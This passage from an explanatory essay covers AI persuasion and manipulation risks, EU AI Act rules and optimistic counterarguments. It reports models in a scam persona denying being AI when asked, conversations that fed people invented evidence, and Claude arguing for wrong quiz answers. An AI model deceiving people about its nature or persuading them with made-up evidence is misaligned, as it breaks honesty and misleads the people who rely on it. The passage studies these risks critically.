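Criminals won't display the label. A model that disclosed it was an AI whenever someone sincerely asked would protect people better, because a scammer couldn't switch that off as easily. This safeguard was missing in late 2025. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as "Are you a bot?" while the models were playing the scam persona, and none ever said it was an AI.

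Another part of the Act, Article 5, bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues use a broader definition of manipulation in their tests, partly because a small harm to each of many people can add up to a large one. For example, an AI might persuade a million voters of something slightly false without causing any one of them significant harm.

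### The optimistic reading

Stafford welcomes the finding that AI persuades mainly with evidence, and he expects the side with the better case to have an advantage over time. He compares language models to books, which also persuade people with facts and which anyone can fill with lies. Readers learned to trust some books and not others, and he expects models that spread falsehoods to lose people's trust in the same way, and with it their power to persuade.

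The 2026 conspiracy experiments seem to count against this argument, because trust in AI rose after conversations full of invented evidence. But the quiz takers who caught Claude arguing for wrong answers became warier of it. This may be because the quiz takers already knew some of the answers, whereas people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory have nothing to check the AI against. If so, Stafford's correction should work only for mistakes that people eventually notice, such as a wrong election date.

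Hackenburg and colleagues also think that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, since it persuades by giving them a lot of information. This depends on whether the information is accurate, whether people can absorb it as fast as the AI supplies it, and what the AI replaces, because much human campaigning is selective or misleading too. Persuasive AI could help a small charity compete with richer rivals, but it could also give the companies that own the models influence over which causes are argued well.

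The traits behind each explanation also have honest uses. A person embarrassed to ask a doctor a basic question may ask a chatbot, and one who distrusts every newspaper may still listen to a machine. The patience that helped the simulated scammer also helps an AI answer a worried parent's tenth question about a vaccine.
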